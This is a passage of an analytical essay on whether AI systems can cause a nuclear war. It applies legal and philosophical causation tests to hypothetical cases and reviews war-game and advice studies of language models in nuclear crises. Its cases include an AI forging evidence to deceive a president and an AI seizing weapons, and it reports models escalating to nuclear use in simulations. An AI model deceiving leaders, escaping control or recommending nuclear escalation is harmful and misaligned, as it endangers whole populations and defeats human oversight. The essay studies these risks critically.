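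The computer's precise figures depended on the information people gave it. KGB officers abroad had orders to look for signs of war, such as lights burning late in government offices. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who secretly worked for Britain, later said that his colleagues reported alarming signs they didn't believe in because Moscow had asked for them. The reports then seemed to confirm Moscow's fears. This closely resembles the over-trust model, because leaders risked mistaking their own assumptions for independent evidence. But Soviet leaders had other reasons to be afraid, including the new American missiles in Europe, so the computer probably added to an existing fear.

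American warning systems also produced false alarms in the same period, and people doubted them in time. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had entered the live system. Officers contacted the radar and satellite stations, which had detected no missiles. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip produced false reports of incoming missiles, and some bomber crews started their engines before officers determined there was no attack.

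On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles in flight. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States would hardly start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he knew the system was new and had faults, but he later said he had not been certain. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as launches. If Petrov had trusted the warning, his superiors would still have had to decide whether to retaliate, so we can't conclude that he alone prevented a war.

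The Patriot air-defence system shows what can happen when people do trust a machine's warning. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members, because the system had classified the plane as an enemy missile. The battery's operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire. According to the British Ministry of Defence's accident summary, their training taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and the battery lacked equipment that would have given them a wider picture of the airspace. Ten days later, a Patriot battery shot down an American navy jet and killed its pilot.

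Distrust of a computer has also led to deaths. Kahn and colleagues recall that in 1988 the computer system on the American warship USS *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner. The crew, under extreme stress, decided otherwise and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

The nuclear false alarms don't show that people can be relied on to catch a machine's errors, because if people had failed to, there might be nobody left to study the failure. The officers in 1979 and 1980 could also check the alarms against radar and satellite reports, while the president in the blockade couldn't check a forecast of enemy intentions that way. The older systems were also known to fail. Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more automation-bias errors with a system that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Petrov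 doubted a new system with known faults, and he might have found it harder to doubt one that had been right for twenty years.

### Blame and cause

The main objection to the misplaced-trust view is that who is to blame for a war is a separate question from what caused it. A pilot who misreads a badly designed altimeter may be to blame for the crash, but the altimeter is still one of its causes. A storm can cause a death without being to blame for it. So the president can be fully answerable for the blockade war, and the AI system can still be one of its causes.

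Erskine and Miller write that existing AI could contribute to the existential threat from nuclear weapons, so they can accept that it is a possible cause without holding it responsible. Their argument about responsibility works well against the claim that the AI should take the blame, but not against the but-for view, which is only that the war would not have happened without the AI. Whether the president's order breaks the legal chain of causation is a separate question with its own rules.

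A defender of the misplaced-trust view could reply that *the* cause of a disaster usually means the thing that should have been different. Investigators blame a fire on a cigarette, for example, rather than on the oxygen it also needed. She might say that software will always make errors, so in the blockade, people should have used it differently. This is a reasonable way to talk, but what should have been different depends on who is asking. For voters, it may be the president's judgement. For the engineers, it is the error in the forecast, which they should fix even if the president ought to have caught it.

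Blaming people also leaves open which people to blame. Kahn and colleagues point out that if military procedures instruct staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies in decisions made at senior levels of the organisation, not in one operator's bias. They make a similar point about Lavender, an AI system Israel used to identify possible targets in Gaza. Early reports suggested officers had only seconds to judge each target. Kahn and colleagues think these reports were probably wrong, and that the way Israel used the system reflected the level of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept. Blaming the AI in such a case would draw attention away from whoever chose that level.

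This view relies on evidence that people defer to machines, but the stronger that evidence is, the less fair it is to blame any one person for deferring. If most experienced radiologists would have made the same mistake, a hospital that punished one of them would not be addressing the cause. Similarly, if nearly any president would have followed the recommendation, much of the blame shifts to the officials who installed the system, especially if they knew about the experiments and provided no way to check the recommendation. People are still responsible, as the view claims, but for procurement and training as much as for the president's judgement.

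However good the forecast was, the president was still responsible for deciding whether to strike first. Even if the enemy really was 80% likely to attack, there was a 20% chance that striking first would start a nuclear war that would not otherwise have happened. A forecast could not determine whether that was an acceptable risk to take with everyone's lives, so if she treated the 80% as an order, she gave up a decision that was hers to make.

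Case 4 is the hardest for this view. If an AI system with its own goal had forged the evidence, and the president had checked it as carefully as anyone could, her trust would have been mistaken but not careless. Officials might still deserve blame for giving such a system access to the command post. But "the AI deceived her" would accurately explain the war, and leaving it out would protect only the people who had built or installed the system.

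## Whether a human order breaks the chain of causes

The forecast led to the deaths in the blockade only because a president ordered a strike, which she could have refused to do. On the but-for view, the AI system is still a cause, because she would have chosen differently without it. But someone who regards the war as a human failure can reply that her order began a new chain of causes and made everything before it background. The lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 12 Hart and Honoré, selections from Causation in the Law* give the example of a stabbing with a knife that a waiter had put on the table. The stabbing would not have happened without the waiter, but nobody would say that he caused it.

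Courts face this problem whenever one person's conduct leads to harm through another person's decision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, lawyers in the English-speaking world usually ask two questions. The first is whether the harm would have happened without the conduct ("cause in fact"), and the second is whether the connection is close enough for the law to hold someone responsible ("proximate" or "legal" cause). A later human decision mostly bears on proximate cause. Courts use these rules to decide whom to punish and who should pay, so the rules can't settle what an AI catastrophe is, but they do show what kind of order would break the chain.

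### Where the but-for test fails

Suppose two AI missile-warning systems mistakenly report an attack in the same minute, and the leader would have retaliated on either report alone. Without one alarm, the other would still have started the war, so neither is a but-for cause. This seems absurd, because the leader had no other reason to launch. Honoré's 2005 version of *Causation in the Law*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes two huntsmen who independently shoot the same person at the same moment. Intuitively, each should answer for the death, yet both seem to escape liability under the but-for test.

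The test can also fail when no single source would have been enough. Suppose a president will strike only if at least two of three sources (an AI system, a general and her intelligence chief) predict an attack, and all three do. If any one of them had not, the other two would still have persuaded her, so none is a but-for cause. This is probably more realistic than the twin alarms, since a president would rarely hear from only one source. Honoré adds that people often decide for several reasons at once. We may know that the reasons together were enough without knowing whether the person would have decided differently if one had been missing.

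One repair is to ask about the exact harm that occurred, including its time and manner. In case 1, an AI system summarises reports for a leader who would have attacked anyway. Without the AI, a clerk might have taken two hours longer to write the summaries. The AI would then be a but-for cause of the war that began at noon, though not of a war that day. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry objects that describing events finely enough can make everything a cause of everything else.

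The NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set") is a better repair. According to *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), the legal philosophers Herbert Hart and Tony Honoré first described it, and Wright later developed it in much greater detail. Under the test, an event is a cause if it belongs to a group of actual events that was enough to produce the outcome, and the rest of the group would not have been enough without it. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) makes explicit that this holds even if some other group would also have been enough.

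In the case of the twin alarms, one such group is A's alarm, the leader's readiness to act on a single alarm, and working missiles. The other two would not produce a war without the alarm, so A's alarm is a cause. B's alarm is also a cause, because replacing A's alarm with B's gives a second such group. In the case of the three sources, the AI system's prediction is a necessary part of the pair it forms with the general's.

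The test depends on knowing what is "enough", and *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) criticises it for never defining this. Honoré reports a related objection, that reliable causal generalisations are mostly limited to inorganic physical processes, while human decisions follow no settled pattern. A lit match in dry straw will start a fire, but no law of nature makes a president attack when she reads a figure of 80%. The test cases avoid this difficulty only by stipulating what each leader would do, which an investigator of a real crisis would have to guess.

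### A small model of a launch

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, proposed a definition that requires the investigator to write such guesses down. *Causal Repair of Learning-enabled Cyber-physical Systems* (2023), an engineering paper that restates the definition, describes the model as a network of variables with no loops. Factors outside the model set the values of "exogenous" variables, while "endogenous" variables depend on other variables in the model.

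For the twin alarms, let A be 1 if system A reports an attack and 0 if it doesn't, and let B be the same for system B. L is 1 if the leader launches, and W is 1 if a war kills everyone. Faulty sensor data, which lie outside the model, set A and B. The rest follows from two equations:

L = 1 if A = 1 or B = 1, and otherwise L = 0

W = L

In the crisis, all four variables equal 1. A cause of W = 1 must meet three conditions. First, the cause and the outcome must both have happened. Second, the outcome must depend on the cause, if necessary with some other variables held fixed. Third, the cause must contain no superfluous parts.

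Unlike the but-for test, this definition lets the investigator hold other variables fixed. If only A changes to 0, B still produces a launch. But if the investigator sets B to 0, then W is 1 when A is 1 and 0 when A is 0, so A's alarm is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is B's. The full definition limits which variables one may change in this way. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) is stricter and lets the investigator hold variables only at the values they actually had. B then has to stay at 1, so A's alarm alone is not a cause. The two alarms together are a cause, and each is part of it.

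In a variant of this case, the officers switch on system B only if A reports nothing, and B has the same fault, so B = 1 − A. In the crisis, A reports an attack and B stays off. Under the but-for test, A's alarm is still not a cause, because B would have raised the same false alarm. In the structural model, the investigator can hold B at 0, its actual value, and then there is no launch without A's alarm. Under either version of the definition, A's alarm caused the war and the idle backup did not. Courts reason the same way when one fire burns down a house shortly before another would have reached it.

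This qualifies the earlier advice to imagine an ordinary substitute in place of the AI. That advice helps a ministry choose between two programs, but even if an older program would have made the same mistake, the AI's mistake still produced the war that happened. If the leader in Case 1 would have attacked without any summaries, the AI's summaries are not a cause on any of these tests. If she needed some summary before she could act, the AI's summary was a cause even though a clerk would have supplied another, because the clerk never wrote one.

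The model treats the leader's order as it would treat a relay that passes the effect along. In the blockade there is only one system, so L = A and W = L, and both the recommendation and the order are causes of the war. Treating the order this way may help engineers trace a fault, but it ignores whether a free choice differs from a relay. The result also depends on which variables the investigator includes, and *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) is largely about what makes a model appropriate. Philosophers haven't settled on one definition of causation either. Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, counts dozens of variations on Pearl's approach and proposes twelve more.

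### When a later decision breaks the chain

Hart and Honoré argued in *Causation in the Law* (1959) that, of all the conditions an event needs, people pick out voluntary human acts and abnormal events or coincidences as its causes. If another such act or event comes between the first one and the outcome, it replaces the first as the cause. Suppose a man lights a fuse to blow up a prison wall, knowing that the explosion will kill a guard, and walks away. The fuse goes out, but a passing stranger relights it for the pleasure of seeing an explosion. Under the usual legal doctrine, the man did not cause the guard's death, even though the guard died just as the man had foreseen.

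A later act breaks the chain of causes only if it is "free deliberate and informed", as *Commonsense causation in the law* (Summers, 2018) quotes the book, and the person intends to exploit the situation that the earlier event created. According to the MIT notes, an act isn't fully voluntary if the person lacked relevant knowledge, acted under duress or in a predicament that somebody else had created, or had no fair choice.

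In case 2, the false alarm, the leader believes that missiles are on their way when there are none. Her order doesn't break the chain because she doesn't know the fact that matters most. In case 4, the AI system has lied to her. Honoré writes that we would naturally say a deceiver caused the deceived person to act. We can say this about her order without first deciding whether a machine can be a deceiver in the full sense, because her ignorance is enough to keep the order from being an informed one.

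In case 5, the state's permission doesn't break the chain of causes, because it came before the system's error and only a later act can break a chain. Case 6 has no human order, but the system's seizure of the weapons might break the chain that leads back to its developers. Hart and Honoré's rule doesn't answer well whether it does, since the rule was written for a world in which only people made choices.

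The MIT notes give two cases in which even a fully voluntary act doesn't break the chain of causes. The first is when someone creates an opportunity that people are known to exploit, such as by leaving a car unlocked in an area with many thefts. The second is when someone gives another person a reason to act. If one person bribes, advises or persuades another to act, we say that he "induced" the act, and he still has a part in it even though the other person agreed.

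Some courts ask whether the harm, or the intervening act, was foreseeable. A ministry that installs a system to rank military options can foresee that a president may choose the top one, so her order would not excuse the ministry. But foreseeability is about what people should have known. Honoré points out that it isn't a causal test and can apply only to human conduct. According to the MIT notes, smoking could have caused lung cancer in the past even if nobody then had reason to suspect it. Similarly, an AI system could cause a war in a way none of its developers could have predicted.

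### The informed leader

Case 3, in which the leader follows an AI's recommendation to strike first, is the hard one. The argument that her order breaks the chain is fairly strong. The president in the blockade knew that 80% was an estimate and that a first strike would kill millions. No missiles were in the air and nobody had threatened her. She could have raised the alert level, telephoned the other government or asked a general to go through the evidence. Her order could break the chain even if most presidents would have done the same, because Hart and Honoré held that a voluntary act could be the cause even when it was natural and probable.

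The first argument that the president's order did not break the chain is that she may have been poorly informed. If the true chance of an enemy strike was 5%, she was badly wrong about the main fact behind her decision, and the case is close to a false alarm. Even if the estimate was sound, she may not have known that the ranking counted only her own country's dead. The second argument is that she got her reason to act from the system. Before its forecast, she had meant to wait. The current encyclopedia entry lists, as one condition for a later human act to break the chain, that the person acts independently of any motive supplied by the earlier party. The stranger at the prison wall met that condition because he had his own reason for relighting the fuse.

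The exception for reasons covers advice, even if the person who gave the order already wanted to protect her country and the system told her only how to do it. Someone who sees the order as a fresh start could object on that ground, but the same is true of most advice. Advice is still a weaker connection than deceit. Honoré says that we would naturally describe a liar or a blackmailer as causing what the other person did, but that weaker influences are only analogous to causes in some respects.

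On balance, the recommendation remains a cause of the war, but how strong a cause depends on what the president understood. If she knew what the forecast was based on, what the ranking left out and how often such systems err, the war was mainly her doing, and the system induced it as a persuasive general might have. If she knew only the figure, her order did much less to break the chain of causes. Oddly for the ministry, this means that the more clearly the screen explains the forecast's weaknesses, the less the system counts as the cause if she attacks anyway.

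### Instrument or adviser

If a fuel gauge sticks at half full and the plane runs out of fuel and crashes, people readily say that the faulty gauge caused the crash, even though the pilot chose not to refuel. If a co-pilot urges the pilot to fly on through a storm and the plane crashes, they are more likely to say that he influenced her decision. The pilot simply acts on the gauge's reading, but she is supposed to weigh the co-pilot's opinion and may reject it.

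An AI system that classifies radar echoes, as in case 2, is an instrument in this sense. The system in the blockade is harder to place because it produced both a figure and a recommendation. Its ranked list looks like an adviser's work. But a president can ask a general why he expects an attack, and notice if he has always wanted a war with that country. If she can't find out how the system reached 80%, she can't weigh its output that way and can only accept or reject it, much as she would a gauge reading. A system that explained its evidence and answered her questions truthfully would be closer to an adviser. If its reasons were fluent but unconnected to how it had reached the figure, it would look like an adviser, but she would have no more to weigh than she would with a gauge.

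Hart and Honoré claimed that the law follows common sense, so it matters how ordinary people classify AI advice. Critics including Stapleton and Wright objected that this common sense was only Hart and Honoré's own intuition about language. Summers accepts this criticism of Hart and Honoré's method but argues that psychological experiments support refined versions of both their principles.

*Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) reports such an experiment on AI advice. In it, 746 people read about a driver at a junction in poor visibility, with another car approaching, and rated who was responsible on a 200-point scale. After a crash, people rated the driver 28 points less responsible if the car's AI warning system had been on than if it had been off, and they rated the system 47 points more responsible. Their ratings of causal influence showed the same pattern.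 Another 194 people read the story with a warning system that didn't use AI, and their ratings of responsibility did not shift significantly. Both groups called the system a tool, but people apparently treated the AI partly as an adviser. They still held the driver 68 points more responsible than the AI after a crash. The story concerns a warning that fails to prevent an accident, so it is only indirect evidence about bad advice that leads to one.

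*AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision* (Liu and Li, 2026) comes closer to case 3. In the study, 300 adults each read one of three versions of a court case in which an AI-assisted recommendation had turned out badly, and rated the human reviewer and the AI on scales from 1 to 7.

| What the AI did | Human's responsibility | AI's responsibility |
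|---|---|---|
| Searched and organised documents | 5.56 | 1.99 |
| Made a recommendation that the reviewer could examine and reject | 4.44 | 3.22 |
| Did most of the analysis, while the reviewer mainly checked for procedural errors | 3.87 | 4.76 |

A president who questions the forecast for an hour resembles the reviewer in the middle row, and one who merely confirms it resembles the reviewer in the last row. People held the AI more responsible than the human only in the last row. The versions differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered. Responsibility is also not the same as causation. But the ratings fit the conclusion that following advice covers different kinds of acts.

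### One cause among several

The table applies the tests to the six cases. Each case involves a single AI system, and an ordinary substitute for that system would not have made the same error.

| Case | But-for cause? | Cause under NESS and the structural model? | Does a human order break the chain, on Hart and Honoré's account? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Background use | No | Only if the leader needed a summary before attacking | Yes, if the AI contributed at all and the leader was properly informed |
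| 2. False alarm | Yes | Yes | No, because she was misinformed |
| 3. Followed recommendation | Yes | Yes | Disputed; the better informed she was, the stronger the case for a break |
| 4. Deliberate deception | Yes | Yes | No, because the AI deceived her |
| 5. Delegated launch | Yes | Yes | No, because the permission came before the error |
| 6. Seizure of weapons | Yes | Yes | No, because nobody gave an order |

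None of these tests makes AI the only cause in cases 1 to 3, because the leader's order and the missiles count as causes too. Hart and Honoré's account can make a misinformed order less important, but the officials who connected the system to the command post also acted voluntarily. The law seldom requires a sole cause. Honoré notes that in most legal contexts, one of several causes can bear responsibility for the whole harm.

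Some legal theorists go further and treat causation as a matter of degree, and American courts may consider the strength of each causal connection when they divide liability among several parties. But a claim that AI was, for example, 30% of the cause of a war would depend partly on an arbitrary choice about how to count. Suppose the chance of a first strike is 5% if nobody recommends it, 20% if only the AI system does, 20% if only a general does, and 60% if both do. The system adds 15 percentage points to the risk if its effect is counted before the general's, and 40 if it is counted after. The 25-point difference arises only when both recommend a strike, and no fact about the crisis determines how much of it to attribute to the system.

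## What AI systems advise in simulated nuclear crises, and how close they are to real ones

In the blockade thought experiment, the system's recommendation raised the chance of war from 5% to 60%. Nobody has measured how much AI advice would influence a real president. Researchers have instead recorded what AI systems do or recommend in simulated crises. The results are mostly relevant to case 3, where someone follows an AI system's recommendation. They are less relevant to case 2, where an AI system misreads sensor data, because the simulations contain no sensors.

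### Language models as national leaders

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment that put language models in charge of invented nations. According to a summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most of the models escalated, suddenly and in no reliable pattern. Some started arms races, which in rare cases ended in the use of nuclear weapons.

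In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had models and national-security experts play the same short war game about a US-China conflict. The players could choose from 21 actions, none of them nuclear, and the models agreed with the experts on about half. On the rest, the differences depended on the model and the instructions. The models' aggressiveness also changed depending on whether the researchers had them act out a discussion among the players or just state a team's moves. The study therefore doesn't show that models are consistently more aggressive than experts, though later papers often cite it as evidence that they are.

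Those models are now several generations old. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested the newer GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played the leaders of two fictional nuclear-armed superpowers in 21 games, against each other and against copies of themselves. On each turn, both sides moved at the same time. Each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an action, and then chose its real action, which could differ from the announced one. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender through protests, conventional fighting and nuclear threats to all-out nuclear war.

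In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. Strategic nuclear attacks, which strike the enemy's homeland, were much rarer. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it went at least that far.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
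| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column makes GPT-5.2 look worse than it was. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 never did, but it twice chose a slightly lower step that the game's accident rule raised to all-out war. The rule gave each nuclear-level action a 5% to 15% chance of becoming one to three steps more severe, and the opponent couldn't tell it was an accident.

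GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. This is worrying for the blockade scenario, where the forecast of a strike within twelve hours created a deadline. Eight of the available actions were concessions, from a minor one to complete surrender, and no model used any of them in 329 turns, although a model that was losing might fight less hard.

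The models' forecasts matter too, because the president in the blockade acted on one. Payne measured them on a scale where all-out war is 1,000 and the first use of tactical nuclear weapons is 450. In games without a deadline, Claude's predictions of its opponent's next move were off by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. GPT-5.2 tended to expect too little aggression and Gemini too much. Under deadlines, the models sometimes seriously underestimated the danger. In one game, Claude was close to winning and took an empty nuclear threat as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic attack and won.

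### What the games can't show

Payne writes that "no one proposes that LLMs should make nuclear decisions" and calls the scenarios deliberately artificial. He also warns that 21 games are too few to establish all the findings with confidence, and that newer models may behave differently.

The scoring is a bigger problem because it rewarded escalation. After each turn, territory shifted towards the side that had escalated further, in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a side that gained enough territory won outright. The game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn. A model choosing the moves most likely to win would therefore escalate, whatever it might advise a real president to do.

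The instructions may have pushed the models in the same direction. Payne based the two countries loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, and described one leader as unpredictable, dramatic and willing to take risks. In some scenarios, the attacking side was told that its opportunity might not come again. Payne replies that every model played both countries and kept its own style in each. He argues that the instructions can't have determined what the models did, because the models behaved very differently with the same instructions.

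That is a good answer to the charge that the models were just replaying the Cold War, but it doesn't address the scoring. Every model had the same reward for escalating, and nuclear weapons went off in all but one of the games. We would expect this result if the rules led to nuclear use and each model's character affected only the steps leading up to it.

Another objection is that nothing was at stake in the game. Payne suggests that fear held back Kennedy and Khrushchev in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and that a model reasons about nuclear war without horror. This would be a serious weakness if the models were standing in for human leaders, but in case 3 the adviser is a machine, and it would have no more to lose in a command post than it had in Payne's game. We don't know whether a model would answer differently if its instructions and data indicated that the crisis was real.

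The models in the games also gave the orders themselves, with no human in the loop, whereas in case 3 a model recommends and a president decides. To assess case 3, we need to know what models recommend when someone asks them for advice.

### Language models as advisers

Jensen and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington and the company Scale AI tested what AI models advise nuclear-armed states to do in a crisis. Two specialists in international relations wrote 76 crisis scenarios, along with 75 on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. For every crisis, eight American and Chinese models each recommended that a nuclear-armed state avoid escalation, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear force. The researchers varied which country was making the decision, asked every question five times with the options in random order,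 and collected about 380,000 answers across all the scenarios.

The models almost never recommended using nuclear weapons. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so most often, in 1.9% of its answers to the crisis scenarios, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. They recommended nuclear threats much more often, in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model. A threat is less dangerous than an attack but may still be unsafe advice. In Payne's games, opponents backed down after only 25% of nuclear-level actions, although human leaders might react differently.

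GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so comparing its results gives a rough idea of how much the format matters. Payne's deadline games lasted 11 turns on average, and GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in every one it played. With a 2% chance of using them on each turn, about the highest rate in the advice study, it would have used them in only about 20% of games of that length. The number of turns therefore explains only a small part of the difference. The hostile opponent, the threat of certain defeat and the scoring probably explain most of the rest. Quoting Payne's 95% as the chance that an AI adviser would call for a nuclear strike misuses the figure.

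But in the advice study, when researchers asked the same model the same crisis question five times, all five answers matched in only 43% of cases. In 24% of cases, the model recommended a nuclear threat or attack on some runs and something non-nuclear on others. If the president saw only one answer, she wouldn't know that a second attempt might have produced the opposite advice. Her staff could run the question several times, which would expose an unstable answer but not a consistently bad one. Gemini was the most consistent model on these questions, and it also recommended using nuclear weapons most often.

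The answers also depended on whom the model was advising. On average, the models recommended a nuclear threat or attack 31% of the time when the decision-maker was North Korea and 10% when it was the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this a bias, since countries have different nuclear doctrines and the models sometimes referred to those doctrines. Still, two governments that described the same crisis to the same system could receive quite different advice.

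Wording had a smaller effect. When the researchers added that the country's survival was at risk and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response, the share of nuclear recommendations rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and the Chinese model GLM. It did not change significantly for the other five models. An alarmed official could therefore influence the answer unintentionally by how they word the question.

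Answering a multiple-choice question is very different from advising in a real crisis. The models couldn't ask for more information, suggest a private message to the other side or consult an ally. In a smaller test, the researchers added "none of the above" to the options, and the models chose it in 19% of the crisis answers, usually to combine or qualify the listed options. The study also had no human comparison, so we can't tell whether human advisers would recommend fewer nuclear threats or be more consistent. And it tested general-purpose models, which a defence ministry would probably connect to its own documents, tools and instructions. Jensen and colleagues say such a system would need its own tests.

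For case 3, the evidence suggests that a current language model asked once for advice in a crisis is unlikely to recommend a nuclear attack but sometimes will, and that its answer may depend on chance or on the wording of the question. The blockade system was more specialised than such a model, and it ranked options by how many of the country's own people would die, which could be enough to put a first strike at the top of the list.

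### How AI advice could prevent a war

These studies tested for advice that might start a war, so they provide little evidence about the wars that good advice might prevent. It is reasonable to think AI would help, because a program could compare a satellite alert with radar readings, the weather and the position of the sun in seconds. In 1983, such a program might have identified the reflected sunlight that caused Stanislav Petrov's false alarm, or at least flagged it to him as a likely explanation.

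It could also give the president more time to think. If officers need six minutes to assess a warning and software needs one, she gains five minutes. In a slower crisis like the blockade, an accurate forecast might calm her. If the system had correctly estimated the chance of an enemy strike at 5%, she would have had less reason to attack than if she had relied on a frightened general.

Some of the simulations fit this hope. In one of Payne's games, Claude concluded that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for plans to strike first, and it de-escalated. When GPT-5.2 played against itself, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns, even though one was slowly losing territory. Gemini, the model that most often recommended nuclear use in the advice study, also recommended no escalation most often, in 58% of its answers to the crisis scenarios.

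Adding an AI check to a warning system may not make people safer if it makes the officers who already check for false alarms less careful. Suppose the system produces 20 false alarms over several decades and officers catch 95% of them, so that one gets through. If an AI check independently catches 90% and the officers stay as careful as before, the expected number that get through falls to 0.1. But if the officers start to rely on the AI and catch only half, the expected number is one, the same as without the AI. Because people readily defer to machines, a ministry can't assume that the officers' performance will stay the same.

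The extra minutes the two presidents would have to think could also disappear if both sides use the time AI saves to act sooner. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to speed up military decisions so that they can act before their adversaries (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

None of these studies tested whether a model can recognise a false alarm, so the case for AI as a safeguard rests mainly on argument. Still, evidence that AI sometimes gives reckless advice doesn't show that a command post would be safer without it, because people give reckless advice too.

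### How close AI is to a nuclear decision

Governments keep most details of their nuclear command systems secret, so outsiders can't say how much AI these systems contain. Robin Geiss, head of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, gave a general warning in October 2026. Lebanon24's *العالم أمام مفترق طرق.. الأمم المتحدة تحذر من خطر عسكري جديد*, an Arabic account of an Associated Press story, reports him as saying that AI was spreading into early warning, intelligence and reconnaissance, and that the room for human judgement was shrinking, even in the nuclear field. This suggests that AI is entering the stages that inform a nuclear decision, but not that any leader has yet received an AI-generated recommendation to strike.

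The best-known military uses of AI are still conventional, such as the American targeting system Maven, which was reportedly used in the war against Iran. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that in September the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Conventional systems can also matter in a nuclear crisis. An ordinary intelligence system would analyse the same kinds of evidence as the one in the blockade, so its forecast could reach the president even if her government had kept AI out of everything it officially calls nuclear command.

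### What governments have promised

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised, in differing terms, to leave any nuclear launch decision to people, according to Jensen and colleagues. The seven are the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan; the other two are Israel and North Korea. India repeated the principle at the United Nations in October 2026. News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) quotes India's delegate as acknowledging that AI in nuclear command and control "raises real questions".

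US President Joe Biden and Chinese leader Xi Jinping reached an understanding about AI and nuclear weapons in Peru in November 2024. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes it as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. Taken literally, that would exclude AI from warning and planning as well as from launching. The understanding is usually read more narrowly, as requiring humans to control the decision to use the weapons. An AI system could still warn of an attack or rank the options, as long as a person gave the order.

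A 2025 vote in the UN General Assembly suggests that several nuclear powers don't want to go further than this. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records a resolution demanding human control and oversight of nuclear "command, control and communications systems", including those that use AI. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it, although all four have promised human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Israel and North Korea also voted against it. The broader demand therefore lacks the support of most of the states it is aimed at. The votes don't prove that any government wants to hand control to a machine, since a government may have objected to something else in the text, such as its reference to the total elimination of nuclear weapons.

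The same division appeared in December 2026, at a conference of the 75 countries that have ratified the treaty banning nuclear weapons. WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* reports that these countries warned that AI in command, communication and early-warning systems could increase nuclear risk. They called on the nine nuclear-armed states, none of which attended, to ensure human control.

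In September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the name doesn't mean the talks concern only systems far more capable than people.

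President Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. In the same interview, he said more narrowly that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times). The president in the blockade would meet that narrower condition just by giving the order.

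It isn't clear how firm the agreement is. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks mentioned it. The Chinese state news agency gave a more general account, quoting Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reports that Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin did issue a joint declaration in Shenzhen that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". That principle doesn't restrict who or what may advise a leader to start a nuclear war.

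### The cases that a human order leaves open

If governments keep their promises of human control, they rule out case 5, in which a state authorises an AI system to launch by itself. That is valuable because a system that could launch without a further order would remove the last chance for someone like Petrov to doubt it.

The governments' promises don't rule out cases 2 and 3, the false alarm and the followed recommendation, because in both a person gives the order, and each government could truthfully say that a human had made the decision. The promises don't prevent case 4 either, since a leader whom an AI system has deceived still gives the order herself. In case 6, they wouldn't stop an AI system that had seized the weapons against the governments' will.

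To cover cases 2 and 3, a commitment would have to address the information a leader receives before she decides. It could require a non-AI source to confirm any AI warning of an attack, or require that a president see the evidence behind a forecast as well as the figure. The 2022 American commitment addresses that information only in part, by also covering the actions that inform a nuclear decision.

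Liao made a similar point to VOA about the agreement in Shenzhen. He said that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under the pressure of war could come to rely on what machines recommend. He added that concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could trigger or escalate a war were still lacking.

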